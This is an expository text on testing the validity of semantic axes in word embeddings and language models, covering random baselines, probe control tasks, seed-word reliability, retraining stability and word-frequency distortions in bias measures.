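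$$E\,|\cos| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi d}} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{300\pi}} \approx 0.046$$

More than half of the 0.08 would therefore appear with an axis that pointed nowhere in particular.

This calculation assumes that vectors spread evenly in all directions, but those in real embeddings don't. Zhang and colleagues took 100,000 random sets of four words from the Google News embedding and measured the cosine between the difference of two word vectors and the difference of the other two. The cosines averaged 0.00 with a standard deviation of 0.09, whereas evenly spread vectors would give a standard deviation of 0.058. By this measure, the embedding behaves as if it had about 120 dimensions instead of 300, so large cosines occur by chance more often than the calculation implies.

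They also scored 48,088 common words on ten gender pairs and found a standard deviation of 0.053. On the DirectBias scale, that is an average of very roughly 0.05 to 0.06 for ordinary words. Occupations, at 0.08, lean along the gender axis more than ordinary words do, but the gap is much smaller than it would be if ordinary words averaged zero.

The principal component holds up much better. For ten random unit vectors, the first component accounts for about 13% of the total, simply because PCA searches for the largest. For $n$ unit vectors with an average cosine of $\rho$ between them, the first component's share is at least

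$$\frac{1 + (n-1)\rho}{n}$$

The difference vectors of the ten gender pairs have an average cosine of about 0.5, so a single direction accounts for at least 55% of their variance. That average is also more than five times the standard deviation Zhang and colleagues measured for random differences, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the shared direction.

The close match between the occupation rankings in word2vec and GloVe is limited evidence against the sceptics, because an arbitrary axis, such as one from "eurozone" to "danced", might also rank occupations similarly in both. Both models learn from how people use words. The weaker correlation with crowdworkers' ratings of stereotypes is more convincing, because there is no reason to expect an arbitrary axis to match those ratings.

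*Matched-null testing of word embedding geometry* (Quigley, 2026) proposes a general way to get such baselines. The first step is to draw artificial vectors from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as the embedding, which keeps the uneven spread of the real vectors but none of their finer structure. The second step is to shuffle the training text and retrain, so that each word keeps its frequency but loses its contexts.

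Quigley applied these two baselines to the overall shape of embeddings, not to named axes, and the results differed greatly between two statistics. The first estimates how many dimensions the vectors locally occupy. It was 26 to 27 for real embeddings and 61 to 71 for the artificial vectors, and at most 13% of this kind of gap remained in models retrained on shuffled text. The second measures how much neighbouring words share their neighbours. It was higher for real embeddings than for the artificial vectors, but word2vec trained on shuffled text reproduced 91% of the excess. An analyst without the second baseline could easily have attributed that excess to meaning. The same two baselines would work for a gender axis.

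### Shuffled labels

Trained classifiers need stricter controls because they can fit even random labels when there are fewer words than dimensions. A theorem that Thomas Cover proved in 1965 implies that a flat boundary in 300 dimensions still has about an even chance of perfectly separating 600 randomly labelled points.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, turned this into a test for probes, which are classifiers that predict a property from a model's vectors. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag that stayed the same in every sentence, so a probe could learn the tags only by memorising them word by word. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

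On ELMo, an early model with contextual embeddings, a linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags and 71.2% of the random ones right. The difference, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A small neural network got 97.3% of the real tags and 92.8% of the random ones right, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. The network's accuracy on real tags alone is therefore very weak evidence about ELMo. The comparison favours linear methods, including semantic axes, although the 71.2% on random tags shows that a linear probe can also memorise a lot.

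*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises the design of the control. "Love" is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others, but its random tag never changes, so the control is a different kind of task, best solved by pure memorisation. This is a fair objection to using selectivity to measure how much grammar a model represents. *Understanding AI from the Inside* takes high selectivity to indicate that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property". This goes too far, because a probe that had learned something merely correlated with the property would also be selective.

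The simplest equivalent for a semantic axis is to shuffle the seed words between the poles, recompute the axis, and compare how well the real and shuffled axes predict words that weren't used as seeds. WEAT comes with a related test, which randomly reassigns the target words between the two sets and recalculates the association. That test can show that two given sets of words differ, but as Antoniak and Mimno point out, it doesn't cover other seed words the analyst could have picked.

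Random labels used as a control also have to resemble the real ones. *Prediction is not Explanation* (2025) used BERT, an early language model, to predict the semantic features of concepts. One control replaced each concept's features with the same number of random ones. BERT's vectors predicted these significantly better than they predicted completely random numbers, because the labels were sparse, even though no model could have learned them. An analyst who compared real features only with completely random numbers would overestimate what BERT represents.

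*Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025) reports an axis that passes two controls. The axis is a direction learned from energy labels in five sets of representations. It accounted for 1.6% to 4.8% of the variance, more than any of 500 random directions. That is a weak test, because any direction near the main spread of the data would beat random ones. The control with shuffled labels is a better test. Removing the learned direction made energy much harder to predict, while removing a direction learned from shuffled labels changed little.

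### Dead salmon and untrained networks

An analyst who tests many semantic axes without correcting for the number of tests can mistake chance correlations for real ones. SemAxis provides 732 axes, and an analyst who correlates all of them with an unrelated outcome should expect about 37 to be significant at the 5% level. Neuroscientists demonstrated the same error in 2009 by showing photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. They deliberately left out the correction for testing thousands of voxels at once, and found voxels that predicted the emotions in the photographs.

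*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on the internals of language models has a similar problem, and that correcting for multiple tests isn't enough to fix it. It proposes running the whole analysis again on networks with random weights. If the real model scores $T$, and the same method is applied to $B$ random networks, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{random networks that score at least } T\}}{B + 1}$$

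With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so 20 are enough to reach the usual 0.05 threshold.

The paper applies this test to three kinds of probe, using 100 random networks for each. Linear probes for sentiment in film reviews beat random guessing at every layer of BERT, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on randomly initialised copies of BERT at any layer. Probes for parts of speech passed the test only in the middle layers. For probes of the latitude and longitude of places in Pythia-160m, the random networks kept the trained input embeddings and randomised only the later layers. The input embeddings accounted for about 45% of the variation. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, and the trained model's final layers did clearly better than the random ones.

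BERT can still have information about sentiment despite this result. Even a random network passes on which words are in a review, and words like "awful" and "wonderful" are enough to make a decent guess. The test measures what training added to the information already in the input. That difference is very important to the claim that sentiment is a feature the model computes, but it hardly matters to a sociologist who wants to measure the sentiment of the reviews.

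### Random pairs and shuffled pairs

The most direct control for an axis built from seed words is to try other seed words. Antoniak and Mimno ran PCA on the ten standard gender pairs, on random pairs, and on the gendered words with their pairings shuffled. Only the original pairs had one dominant component, and the words at its extremes divided fairly well into feminine and masculine. With shuffled pairs, "son", "father", "mother" and "aunt" all landed at the same end. van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Badder Seeds*, rewrote the code from scratch and got the same pattern, so the gender axis passes this control in two independent implementations.

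When Antoniak and Mimno shuffled the words among social class pairs such as richest–poorest, the first principal component accounted for more of the variance than it had with the correct pairs. The same happened with pairs of pleasant and unpleasant words.

A large first component means that the word pairs share some contrast, but it need not be the one the analyst had in mind. Suppose the first coordinate is gender and the second is the difference between pronouns and family words, with "she" at (1, −1.5), "he" at (−1, −1.5), "daughter" at (1, 1.5) and "son" at (−1, 1.5). The correct pairs both have the difference (2, 0), which is entirely gender. Pairing "she" with "son" and "daughter" with "he" instead gives (2, −3) and (2, 3). The squared entries then add up to 8 for gender and 18 for pronouns against family words, so the first component is pronouns against family words, with 69% of the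 total.

The average difference is (2, 0) under either pairing. Kozlowski and colleagues average their class pairs, so this failure doesn't apply to their axis, which survey ratings also support. The failure does count against a class axis found by PCA and supported only by the variance it explains.

Passing these controls rules out chance, but an axis that consistently measures the wrong thing can also pass, because shuffling destroys unintended patterns along with the intended one. In the *New York Times* embedding, the masculine end of the successful gender axis consisted of "his", "himself", "baseball", "pitching" and "syndergaard". Noah Syndergaard pitched for the New York Mets, and the articles date from April to June 2016, during the baseball season.

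## Whether an axis survives different seed words and retraining

The gender axis outperformed random and shuffled pairs, but those controls only compare it with meaningless alternatives. Analysts also have to choose among reasonable options, such as she–he or woman–man, "professor" or "professors", and one training run or another. If a word's score depends heavily on these choices, the score partly reflects them, even when the axis as a whole is real.

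### Ten seed pairs as ten annotators

Zhang and colleagues tested this on 320 professions in the Google News embedding. They treated each of the ten standard gender pairs as an annotator who labels every profession feminine or masculine, according to the sign of its score. Two annotators who flip coins agree half the time, so a raw percentage of agreement would be misleading. Kappa corrects for this:

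$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often the annotators use each label. If two annotators each label half the professions feminine, $P_e$ is 0.5, and if they agree on 80% of the professions, kappa is 0.6. Fleiss' kappa is used for more than two annotators and averages the agreement over all pairs.

Agreement among the ten seed pairs, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.45 with DirectBias, 0.42 with RIPA and 0.29 with the neighbourhood bias metric, which compares the numbers of feminine-leaning and masculine-leaning words among a word's 100 nearest neighbours. If the labels were evenly split, a kappa of 0.45 would mean two seed pairs typically agree on about 72% of professions. Only about a quarter of the professions kept the same direction across all ten pairs with DirectBias or RIPA, and fewer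 than 15% did with the neighbourhood metric.

The form of a word also affects its label. With she–he and DirectBias, "surgeon" is masculine and "surgeons" is feminine. Across 230 professions, the average kappa between singular and plural was 0.46 for DirectBias, 0.52 for RIPA and 0.56 for the neighbourhood metric. Capitalising the seeds also changed many labels. With DirectBias, agreement was 0.65 between she–he and She–He, but only 0.03 between gal–guy and Gal–Guy. "Guy" is also a first name, which may explain the last result, but the difference between "surgeon" and "surgeons" is harder to explain.

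Switching between DirectBias and RIPA changed far fewer labels than switching seed pairs. When Zhang and colleagues kept the seed pair fixed, the two formulas had an average agreement of 0.83. The neighbourhood metric's agreement with either formula was just under 0.5, so switching to it changed about as many labels as switching seed pairs. Switching between man–woman and king–queen reversed the direction of 91 of the 320 professions. Ethayarajh and colleagues had used these two pairs as their example when they argued that RIPA is robust to a change of pair if the two difference vectors are roughly the same.

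### How much agreement to expect

These numbers look bad for semantic axes, but even good axes would disagree fairly often on this test. The difference vectors of the ten pairs have an average cosine of 0.5. If the professions' vectors were spread evenly in all directions, two axes with a cosine of $\rho$ would give a word the same sign with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

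For $\rho = 0.5$ this is two thirds, which corresponds to a kappa of 0.33. Ten axes with pairwise cosines of 0.5 would all agree on 2/11 of the words, or 18%. The seed pairs agree slightly more than this on both measures. Zhang and colleagues' results are therefore what we would expect if each pair were a noisy measurement of a direction that all ten share.

That supports the shared direction, but it doesn't justify scoring individual words with a single seed pair. Zhang and colleagues are right that many such scores depend more on the seed pair than on the word.

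Using signs also makes the test strict. A profession near zero can change sign after a tiny change in its score, and zero isn't a neutral point. If one seed pair moved every profession toward the feminine end by the same amount, many signs would change while the ranking stayed the same.

The sizes of the changes suggest that something like this happens. Zhang and colleagues found that changing the seed pair moved a profession's score by more than one standard deviation of common words' scores 69% of the time for DirectBias and 66% for RIPA. If the scores from two pairs had the same spread, the same average and a correlation of 0.5, the figure would be about 32%. Professions vary more in gender than common words do, which explains part of the gap, and shifts of the whole list may explain some of the rest. For analysts who only compare words with each other, rank correlations between the scores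 from different seed pairs would be a better test.

### Retraining

Word2vec training starts from random numbers, so two runs on the same text produce different vectors. Rotating the whole space would be harmless, but the words can also move relative to one another.

Antoniak and Mimno (2018), in *Evaluating the Stability of Embedding-based Word Similarities*, studied small changes in the training text. The distances between words and their nearest neighbours were very sensitive to these changes. For every method they tried, the presence of specific documents could make a substantial difference, and the problem was worse in small collections. They recommend never relying on a single embedding, and instead averaging over embeddings trained on several bootstrap samples, each made by drawing documents at random with repeats allowed.

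However, a word's nearest neighbours are different from its position on an axis. In *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021) tested gender scores directly. They trained 32 word2vec and 32 GloVe embeddings on each of three collections of text, two from Reddit forums and one from Wikipedia, varying only the random numbers. They scored words with 23 gender pairs and three formulas, and measured three kinds of reliability that psychologists use for questionnaires.

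| Kind of reliability | What varies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Test-retest reliability | The random numbers in training | High for most words |
| Internal consistency | The seed pairs, or the words in a topic list | Mostly acceptable |
| Inter-rater consistency | The scoring formula | Low |

Du and colleagues measured test-retest reliability with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in a word's scores across seed pairs that persists from one training run to the next. A high value means that the choice of seed pair typically changes the word's score more than retraining does. Most words had a correlation above 0.6. With word2vec trained on Wikipedia, 0.1% of the full vocabulary fell below 0.5, compared with 0.01% of a list of 10,000 common words.

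Randomness in training is therefore a minor problem for gender axes in collections this large, all of which had more than 130 million tokens. But Du and colleagues retrained on the same documents each time, so their result doesn't settle Antoniak and Mimno's concern, and a historian with a few hundred diaries still needs the bootstrap.

The three formulas' low inter-rater consistency may partly reflect differences in scale, which makes it less worrying. Their scores for the target words correlated at 0.84 to 0.92, but an intraclass correlation can be much lower than an ordinary correlation when two formulas produce scores with different spreads. In Zhang and colleagues' data, the standard deviation was 0.053 for DirectBias and 0.239 for RIPA. Even if two formulas with those spreads ordered every word identically, their intraclass correlation could be only 0.42 unless the analyst rescaled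 the scores first. The ordinary correlations, which are high, matter more to a researcher who ranks words.

A word list's internal consistency depended on the corpus as well as the words. Du and colleagues measured it with Cronbach's alpha, for which 0.7 is a common minimum, and the 23 gender pairs mostly passed. So did most topic lists, such as eight words for family. But the list for mathematics was consistent in a forum about science and often inconsistent in one about history, so a list validated on one corpus may not work on another.

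### Why more pairs help

Du and colleagues found that a set of gender pairs is fairly consistent, and Zhang and colleagues found that single pairs often disagree. Both can be true because averaging reduces noise. Suppose an analyst averages $n$ difference vectors of length 1, where any two have a cosine of about $\rho$. If a second analyst does the same with $n$ other pairs of the same kind, the cosine between their two axes will be about

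$$r_n = \frac{n\rho}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

The cosine between the two averages rises with the number of pairs $n$ because each average's squared length is $(1 + (n-1)\rho)/n$, which shrinks toward $\rho$ as the variation specific to each pair averages out, while their dot product stays at $\rho$. With $\rho = 0.5$, the cosine is 0.5 for single pairs and 0.91 for lists of ten. Psychologists use the same formula for the cosine, named after Spearman and Brown, to predict how much more reliable a questionnaire becomes with more questions.

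The formula also shows why an analyst should check $\rho$ before trusting a list. Andrei Boutyline and Ethan Johnston proposed this check in 2023 under the name PairDir. It measures how parallel the pair differences are, by averaging the cosine over all combinations of two pairs:

$$\text{PairDir} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \cos(d_i, d_j)$$

The documentation for text2map, a text analysis package, applies PairDir to a soft–hard axis that Kozlowski and colleagues used. PairDir scores each pair by how well its difference lines up with the other pairs' differences.

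| Seed pair | Score |
|---|---|
| soft–hard | 0.297 |
| softest–hardest | 0.256 |
| softer–harder | 0.229 |
| supple–tough | 0.192 |
| fluffy–firm | 0.144 |
| pliable–rigid | 0.124 |
| mushy–solid | 0.110 |
| delicate–dense | −0.004 |
| Average | 0.169 |

"Delicate" and "dense" are not really opposites, and their difference has nothing in common with the differences between the other pairs. By the formula above, two independent lists of eight pairs this loosely related would give axes about 52 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.62. Dropping delicate–dense raises the average to 0.226 and the expected cosine to 0.67, even though the list is shorter.

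Boutyline and Johnston prefer to replace the bad word. They substitute each of roughly 100,000 words for "delicate", keep the 100 with the highest PairDir, and then pick by hand the one that best expresses the intended contrast with "dense". Picking by hand is essential because a word can score higher without fitting the contrast. In a text2map example that pairs 100 random words with "dense", "vomitous" scores highest. Its score of 0.057 is poor, but still higher than that of the more plausible "delicate".

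The top three pairs in the table also show how redundant pairs can inflate PairDir. Soft–hard, softer–harder and softest–hardest resemble one another because they are three forms of one pair. An analyst could raise the average by adding more near-copies without learning anything more about softness. The formula for $r_n$ has the same weakness, because it assumes that a second analyst would pick pairs with the same kind of redundancy.

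Even so, Boutyline and Johnston report that PairDir "consistently outperforms other reliability metrics in explaining axis accuracy", so parallel pairs are some evidence that an axis is valid as well as repeatable.

### Testing seeds on words left out of the axis

Analysts often choose seeds by intuition or take them from earlier papers. Zhang and colleagues point out that it is unclear why Bolukbasi and colleagues chose their ten gender pairs, which have since become standard. In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno reviewed 178 seed selections from earlier work, found that the choice can greatly affect the measured bias, and urged researchers to examine and document their seeds. Choosing seeds automatically causes other problems. SemAxis expands each pole with its seed word's nearest neighbours. In *Discovering Differences in the Representation of People using Contextualized Semantic Axes*,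 Lucy, Tadimeti and Bamman (2022) note that this fails for the axis from "green" to "experienced", because the neighbours of "green" include "red" and not "inexperienced".

Lucy and colleagues took their seeds from WordNet, a dictionary database that groups synonyms and links opposites. They built 723 axes, with an average of nearly ten adjectives per pole, and tested each axis by leaving out one word at a time. For an axis from beautiful to ugly, they would remove "pretty", build the axis from the remaining words, and check whether "pretty" falls on the beautiful side. They called an axis consistent if the words left out of each pole were on the correct side on average.

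In GloVe, 503 of the 723 axes passed, or about 70%. The test is lenient, since two meaningless groups of words would pass roughly a quarter of the time. East–west and left–right were among the worst failures, probably because the words in each pair appear in nearly the same contexts. Two words can therefore be listed as opposites in a dictionary even when the embedding has no usable axis between them.

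Lucy and colleagues then tried contextual embeddings from BERT. With vectors from randomly chosen sentences, only 393 axes passed. The best method used sentences in which BERT, with the adjective hidden, gave its synonyms a higher probability than its antonyms. When they also standardised each coordinate of the vectors, 512 axes passed. Three students ranked five methods by how well the resulting adjectives described groups of occupations, and methods with more self-consistent axes generally ranked higher. Five methods are too few to prove much, but the result agrees with what Boutyline and Johnston found for PairDir.

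In *A Simulation-Based Slope Metric for Anchor List Reliability in Word Embedding Spaces*, Taylor, Stoltz and colleagues (2025) developed a more gradual version of this idea, the anchor reliability coefficient ("anchor" is their word for a seed word). If there are six seed words at each pole, the software picks three at random from each pole to build the axis and keeps the other three for testing.

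The software then builds seven documents of three words each. The first contains the three test words from one pole. The next two replace those words, one at a time, with unrelated ones, and the fourth contains only unrelated words. The last three replace the unrelated words, one at a time, with the test words from the opposite pole. If the seed words work, the documents' similarity to the axis should fall steadily from the first to the last. The software fits a straight line to the similarities and records its slope. It repeats this process 100 times with different splits of the seed words, and the average slope is the coefficient.

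A slope near zero means that, along the axis, the seeds at a pole are hardly more similar to each other than to unrelated words. The software also records how much the similarity changes when a seed word is removed, which helps the analyst find weak seeds. Unlike PairDir, the method doesn't need matched pairs. Taylor and colleagues validated it against word lists from experts and crowdworkers and against social media posts that experts had annotated.

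The size of the slope is more informative than the accompanying significance test, which deserves less trust. The package's code, *R/utils-embedding-relco.R*, runs an ordinary t-test on the 100 slopes as if they were independent measurements. But every run reuses the same seeds and the same unrelated words, which the program draws once and only reorders between runs. More runs will therefore make the p-value smaller without adding evidence about other seeds or other unrelated words.

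Seed choice is hardest for concepts without natural opposites, such as race. *Anchoring race* (2026) applies statistical measures of seed quality to several ways of representing race, in embeddings of Google News, South African news and Wikipedia. First names and surnames, which can replace ambiguous words like "black" and "white", worked well. Sub-Saharan African names opposite European ones gave the most stable axes across the three embeddings and the highest correlations with human ratings. American names carried over less well, as one would expect if a name marks race only for people who know the society it comes from.

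### A thousand concepts in language models

Analysts of static embeddings soon run out of good seed words, but for a language model they can generate as many example texts as they can afford. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, generated stories for 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts related to AI safety, such as honesty and deception. Two language models, given a short description of each contrast, wrote 1,000 stories for each pole, across five languages and ten genres. Each story had a counterpart for the opposite pole with the same characters and situation. The roughly two million stories cost about \$500.

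Scherbakov and colleagues fed the stories to Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 8 or 9 billion parameters each. They averaged the hidden states for each pole and subtracted one average from the other. To test consistency, they built the same axis from separate samples of stories and compared the results.

| Stories per pole in each sample | Cosine between the two axes |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.39–0.47 |
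| 128 | 0.91–0.93 |
| 500, with couples kept together | 0.994–0.995 |

The averaging formula fits the first two rows well. A cosine of 0.43 with eight stories implies that $\rho$ is about 0.09 for differences between single stories, and the formula then predicts 0.92 for 128 stories. For 500 stories it predicts about 0.98, but the actual disagreement was only about a quarter of what this implies, probably because the stories were matched. Matched stories share a plot and characters, which cancel in the subtraction, whereas the two poles in the smaller samples were drawn independently.

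An axis can be useful for classification long before its direction stabilizes. With eight stories per pole, the axis ranked random pairs of new stories, one from each pole, in the correct order 81% to 93% of the time. Many different directions can separate the same two groups, so good classification is weak evidence that an analyst has found a reproducible direction.

With so many related concepts, some axes might be duplicates. In Qwen, the axis from coldness to warmth has a cosine of 0.943 with the axis from indifference to empathy, while its median cosine with all the other axes is 0.163. To check whether such neighbours are distinguishable, Scherbakov and colleagues divided the distance from each axis to its nearest neighbour by the axis's sampling error, estimated from the two halves of its stories. The ratio was above 2.4 for every concept in all three models. The warmth and empathy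 axes are about 19 degrees apart, while two halves of the stories for one concept typically give axes about 6 degrees apart.

They also checked the axes outside the synthetic stories. For each axis, they searched samples of 128,000 chat exchanges and 128,000 web passages for the texts with the strongest scores, and another language model judged whether the highlighted words expressed the concept. Every axis had at least one confirmed example in each model family. But only about half of the top-ranked texts contained a confirmed example, so a high score does not reliably show that the concept is present.

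To steer the model, they added each axis to its hidden states while it answered neutral prompts. A judge model rated the answers from 0 to 2 for the concept, relevance and fluency, and the combined score averaged 1.18 to 1.27 at the best settings. At the highest strength, steering toward the second pole of each pair made 47% of Qwen's answers repetitive.

### Precise but possibly off target

The ratio of 2.4 measures precision. Its error term accounts for the random split of stories into halves, but both halves come from the same two story-writing models. When Scherbakov and colleagues compared axes built from one model's stories with axes built from the other's, the median cosine in Qwen was 0.870, an angle of about 30 degrees. Changing the story-writing model therefore typically rotates an axis more than the 19 degrees between warmth and empathy. The axes still classified the other model's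 stories almost perfectly, so they share the intended contrast. But each axis also reflects how a particular model writes, and adding more stories from that model would not remove this.

Averaging makes an axis converge on whatever its examples have in common. For instance, "sorry" appears in 39 of the 200 English stories about admitting an error and in none of the 200 about hiding one. Word counts alone separated the two poles of most concepts almost perfectly. To test whether the axes merely detect such words, Scherbakov and colleagues replaced the 60 most distinctive words for ten concepts and rebuilt the axes. Eight of the ten kept a cosine of at least 0.94 with the original, so those axes don't depend mainly on a few telltale words. The axis for utilitarian reasoning dropped to 0.78. Subtler differences in vocabulary or style that run through all the stories could still affect the axes.

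With word seeds, the most consistent pairs are not always the most valid. Zhang and colleagues consider she–he and woman–man the most robust of their ten, but woman–man was close to useless at recognising stereotypes. On 58 trait words from a psychological inventory of gender roles and 26 gendered animal names, the kappas between DirectBias and the correct labels were:

| Seed pair | Stereotyped traits | Animal names |
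|---|---|---|
| woman–man | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| she–he | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| mother–father | 0.45 | 0.23 |

The exact figures are uncertain because the word lists are short, but they suggest that some of the disagreement between seed pairs isn't noise. Woman–man seems better for measuring what words mean, and mother–father for measuring what people associate with women and men. An average of the two would be more stable than either, but it would blend two concepts that an analyst may want to keep separate.

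A stable axis with the right poles can also be misread. When Lucy and colleagues scored occupations on their most consistent BERT axes, health occupations came out close to "unhealthy", "pathologic" and "asthmatic". The seeds are sound, and the association is real because doctors and nurses work with sick people, but it doesn't mean that the text describes doctors as unhealthy.

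## Whether word frequency and unequal poles distort the scores

An axis can pass the consistency tests even if it measures word frequency instead of meaning. For example, "he" is more common than "she" in most large collections of text, and retraining the embedding doesn't change that.

### How frequency affects a vector

Frequency changes both the length and the position of a word's vector. For length, Ethayarajh and colleagues rely on an earlier finding that the squared length of a word2vec vector depends linearly on the logarithm of the word's probability:

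$$\|v_w\|^2 = \alpha_1 \log p(w) + \alpha_2$$

The direction of the effect varies. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan et al., 2026) cites evidence that frequent tokens have shorter embeddings than rare ones.

Word frequency affects a word's position through the uneven spread of the vectors, called anisotropy. Mu and Viswanath (2017) found in *All-but-the-Top* that the average vector of an embedding is between a sixth and a half as long as a typical word vector, so all words share a large common component. After they subtracted it, a few directions still accounted for much of the remaining variation, and the top two correlated closely with word frequency.

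Some of this comes from the training algorithm rather than from language. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (2025) traces the common component in language models to Adam, a widely used optimiser. With plain gradient descent, the updates that the output layer makes to the token embeddings sum to zero at each step, so they can't move the average embedding. Adam rescales the updates so that they no longer cancel, and the average can shift.

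### How WEAT can give a neutral word a gender

A cosine divides by the lengths of both vectors, so a difference in length between two seed words affects the score. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove this for WEAT with one seed word at each pole, $x$ and $y$. Under their assumptions, a word $w$ is neutral if its dot products with $x$ and $y$ are equal. Its association is then

$$\cos(w,x) - \cos(w,y) = \frac{w \cdot x}{\|w\|}\left(\frac{1}{\|x\|} - \frac{1}{\|y\|}\right)$$

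This is zero only if the seeds have the same length and hence the same frequency. (It is also zero if $w \cdot x = 0$, an exception that the proof leaves out.)

Suppose "he" has length 2.5, "she" has length 2, and "table" has length 1 and a dot product of 1 with each. The cosine of "table" is 0.4 with "he" and 0.5 with "she", so it is higher with "she" by 0.1. If "lamp" also has length 1 but a dot product of 0.5 with each, the difference is only 0.05. WEAT would therefore rate "table" as more feminine than "lamp", although both words are neutral. RIPA gives both words zero because it doesn't divide by the separate lengths of "he" and "she".

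Ethayarajh and colleagues conclude that WEAT systematically overestimates bias, but their proof doesn't fully support that conclusion. The error can be in either direction, so it can also hide a real association.

Their other proposition is that if each target set contains a single word, the effect size is always 2 or −2, the largest possible values. With associations $s_1$ and $s_2$, the numerator is $s_1 - s_2$ and the standard deviation is $|s_1 - s_2|/2$, so the ratio is ±2 however small the difference is. For example, "door" is more masculine than "curtain" when the seeds are "masculine" and "feminine", but more feminine when they are "woman" and "man", and the effect size is 2 in both cases.

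They report p-values of zero for both results, which is misleading. Two target words allow only two arrangements, and the WEAT formula counts only arrangements that score higher than the observed one. If it also counted the observed arrangement, as permutation tests normally do, the p-value would be 0.5. The standard WEAT tests avoid this problem because they use between 6 and 32 words in each target set. But their effect sizes measure how cleanly the two sets separate, not how large the difference is.

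### Gender scores from shuffled text

Ethayarajh and colleagues thought the frequency problem would often go unnoticed for gender, because pairs such as "man" and "woman" are about equally common. But in Wikipedia, "he" occurs 11.8 million times and "she" 3.5 million times. Across a standard list of eight seeds per pole, the geometric mean frequency of the masculine seeds is about three times that of the feminine seeds.

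Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2022), in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, used these seeds to score whole vocabularies. They subtracted each word's average cosine with the masculine seeds from its average cosine with the feminine ones. In a published GloVe embedding, the 3,000 or so most frequent words leaned masculine and rarer words leaned feminine. In skip-gram, the version of word2vec that predicts a word's neighbours from the word itself, the hundred most frequent words leaned strongly masculine. They found similar patterns when they trained both methods on Wikipedia.

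To rule out the possibility that frequent words simply have more masculine contexts, Valentini and colleagues retrained the embeddings on five shuffled copies of Wikipedia, the same kind of baseline that Quigley uses. A valid measure should have shown no gender lean for any word. Instead, the masculine lean grew with frequency in both GloVe and skip-gram, and it was large for words with more than about 10,000 occurrences. Rare words leaned feminine in GloVe and slightly masculine in skip-gram.

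Their remedy is to skip the embedding and count. The score becomes

$$\log \frac{p(w\,|\,\text{feminine seeds})}{p(w\,|\,\text{masculine seeds})}$$

which is the same kind of log ratio that, in theory, gives the gender axis its meaning. This score had no clear dependence on frequency, though it leaned slightly masculine throughout. It has real costs, because it is noisy for rare words and misses second-order similarity (shared neighbours), which is much of what an embedding adds to simple counts.

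In a follow-up, Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, changed the frequency of one seed. They deleted random sentences containing "he" until the word occurred a million, 100,000 or 10,000 times, and scored over 4,000 words by their cosine with "she" minus their cosine with "he". The three methods reacted differently:

| Method | Effect of making "he" rarer |
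|---|---|
| Skip-gram | Frequent words shift toward "she", others hardly move |
| FastText (a relative of word2vec that also uses pieces of words) | Words of all frequencies shift toward "she" |
| GloVe | Frequent words shift toward "she", rare words toward "he" |

In GloVe, "war" and "battle" could score as more feminine than "hostess", and "lioness" as more masculine than "wrestler". These reversals take an extreme imbalance in word frequency (at 10,000 occurrences, "he" is over 300 times rarer than "she"), so they don't show how much frequency usually distorts the scores. Axes from "poor" to "rich" and from "European" to "African" behaved similarly, so the problem isn't specific to gender.

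### Rare names and unpleasant words

Word frequency is most misleading when it is related to what a researcher wants to explain. In *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022) studied 1.12 billion tweets from 214 American metropolitan areas. They trained one word2vec model on tweets from all the areas, then continued its training separately on 500,000 tweets from each area. For each area, they used WEAT to measure how much more closely white names were associated with pleasant words than Black names were.

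They compared these scores with five measures of racial attitudes and segregation. The table gives standardised coefficients, with an asterisk marking those significant at the 5% level.

| Measure | No controls | Controlling for Black share of population | Controlling for Black share of names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit bias | 0.23* | 0.12* | 0.06 |
| Explicit bias | 0.23* | 0.16* | 0.10 |
| Racial resentment | −0.19* | −0.09 | −0.05 |
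| Opposition to affirmative action | −0.23* | −0.12 | −0.08 |
| Residential segregation | −0.19* | −0.12 | −0.12 |

Three of the original correlations have the wrong sign. For example, areas with more racial resentment had less bias by WEAT. Van Loon and colleagues think this happens because people use positive words more often than negative ones, and embeddings put frequent words near other frequent words. Black names are rare in tweets from areas where few Black people live, so they end up nearer to the unpleasant words, regardless of what anyone writes about Black people.

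This explanation fits the data well, but van Loon and colleagues overstate it when they call the measured bias a complete artefact. The coefficient for segregation was also −0.12 with their standard demographic controls, and was significant there, so the control for names mainly made this estimate less precise. Name frequency could also be related to real differences in attitudes, which the control would then remove. The study does show that WEAT did not detectably improve predictions of these outcomes beyond what a count of names provided.

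### Frequency in language models

Valentini's and van Loon's teams both studied static embeddings, but frequency can affect language models differently. In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) compared cosines in BERT with human judgments and found that cosine understates the similarity of frequent words, even after controlling for multiple meanings. Frequent words look too similar in static embeddings, so a correction that works for word2vec could make BERT's scores worse.

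Bernas and colleagues studied newer models, measuring how far token embeddings moved around their average position late in training. In the Pythia and SmolLM2 models, frequent tokens tended to move less, with a correlation of about −0.5 between distance and log frequency. The correlation was weak or absent in EuroBERT, possibly because its developers balanced the training data across languages.

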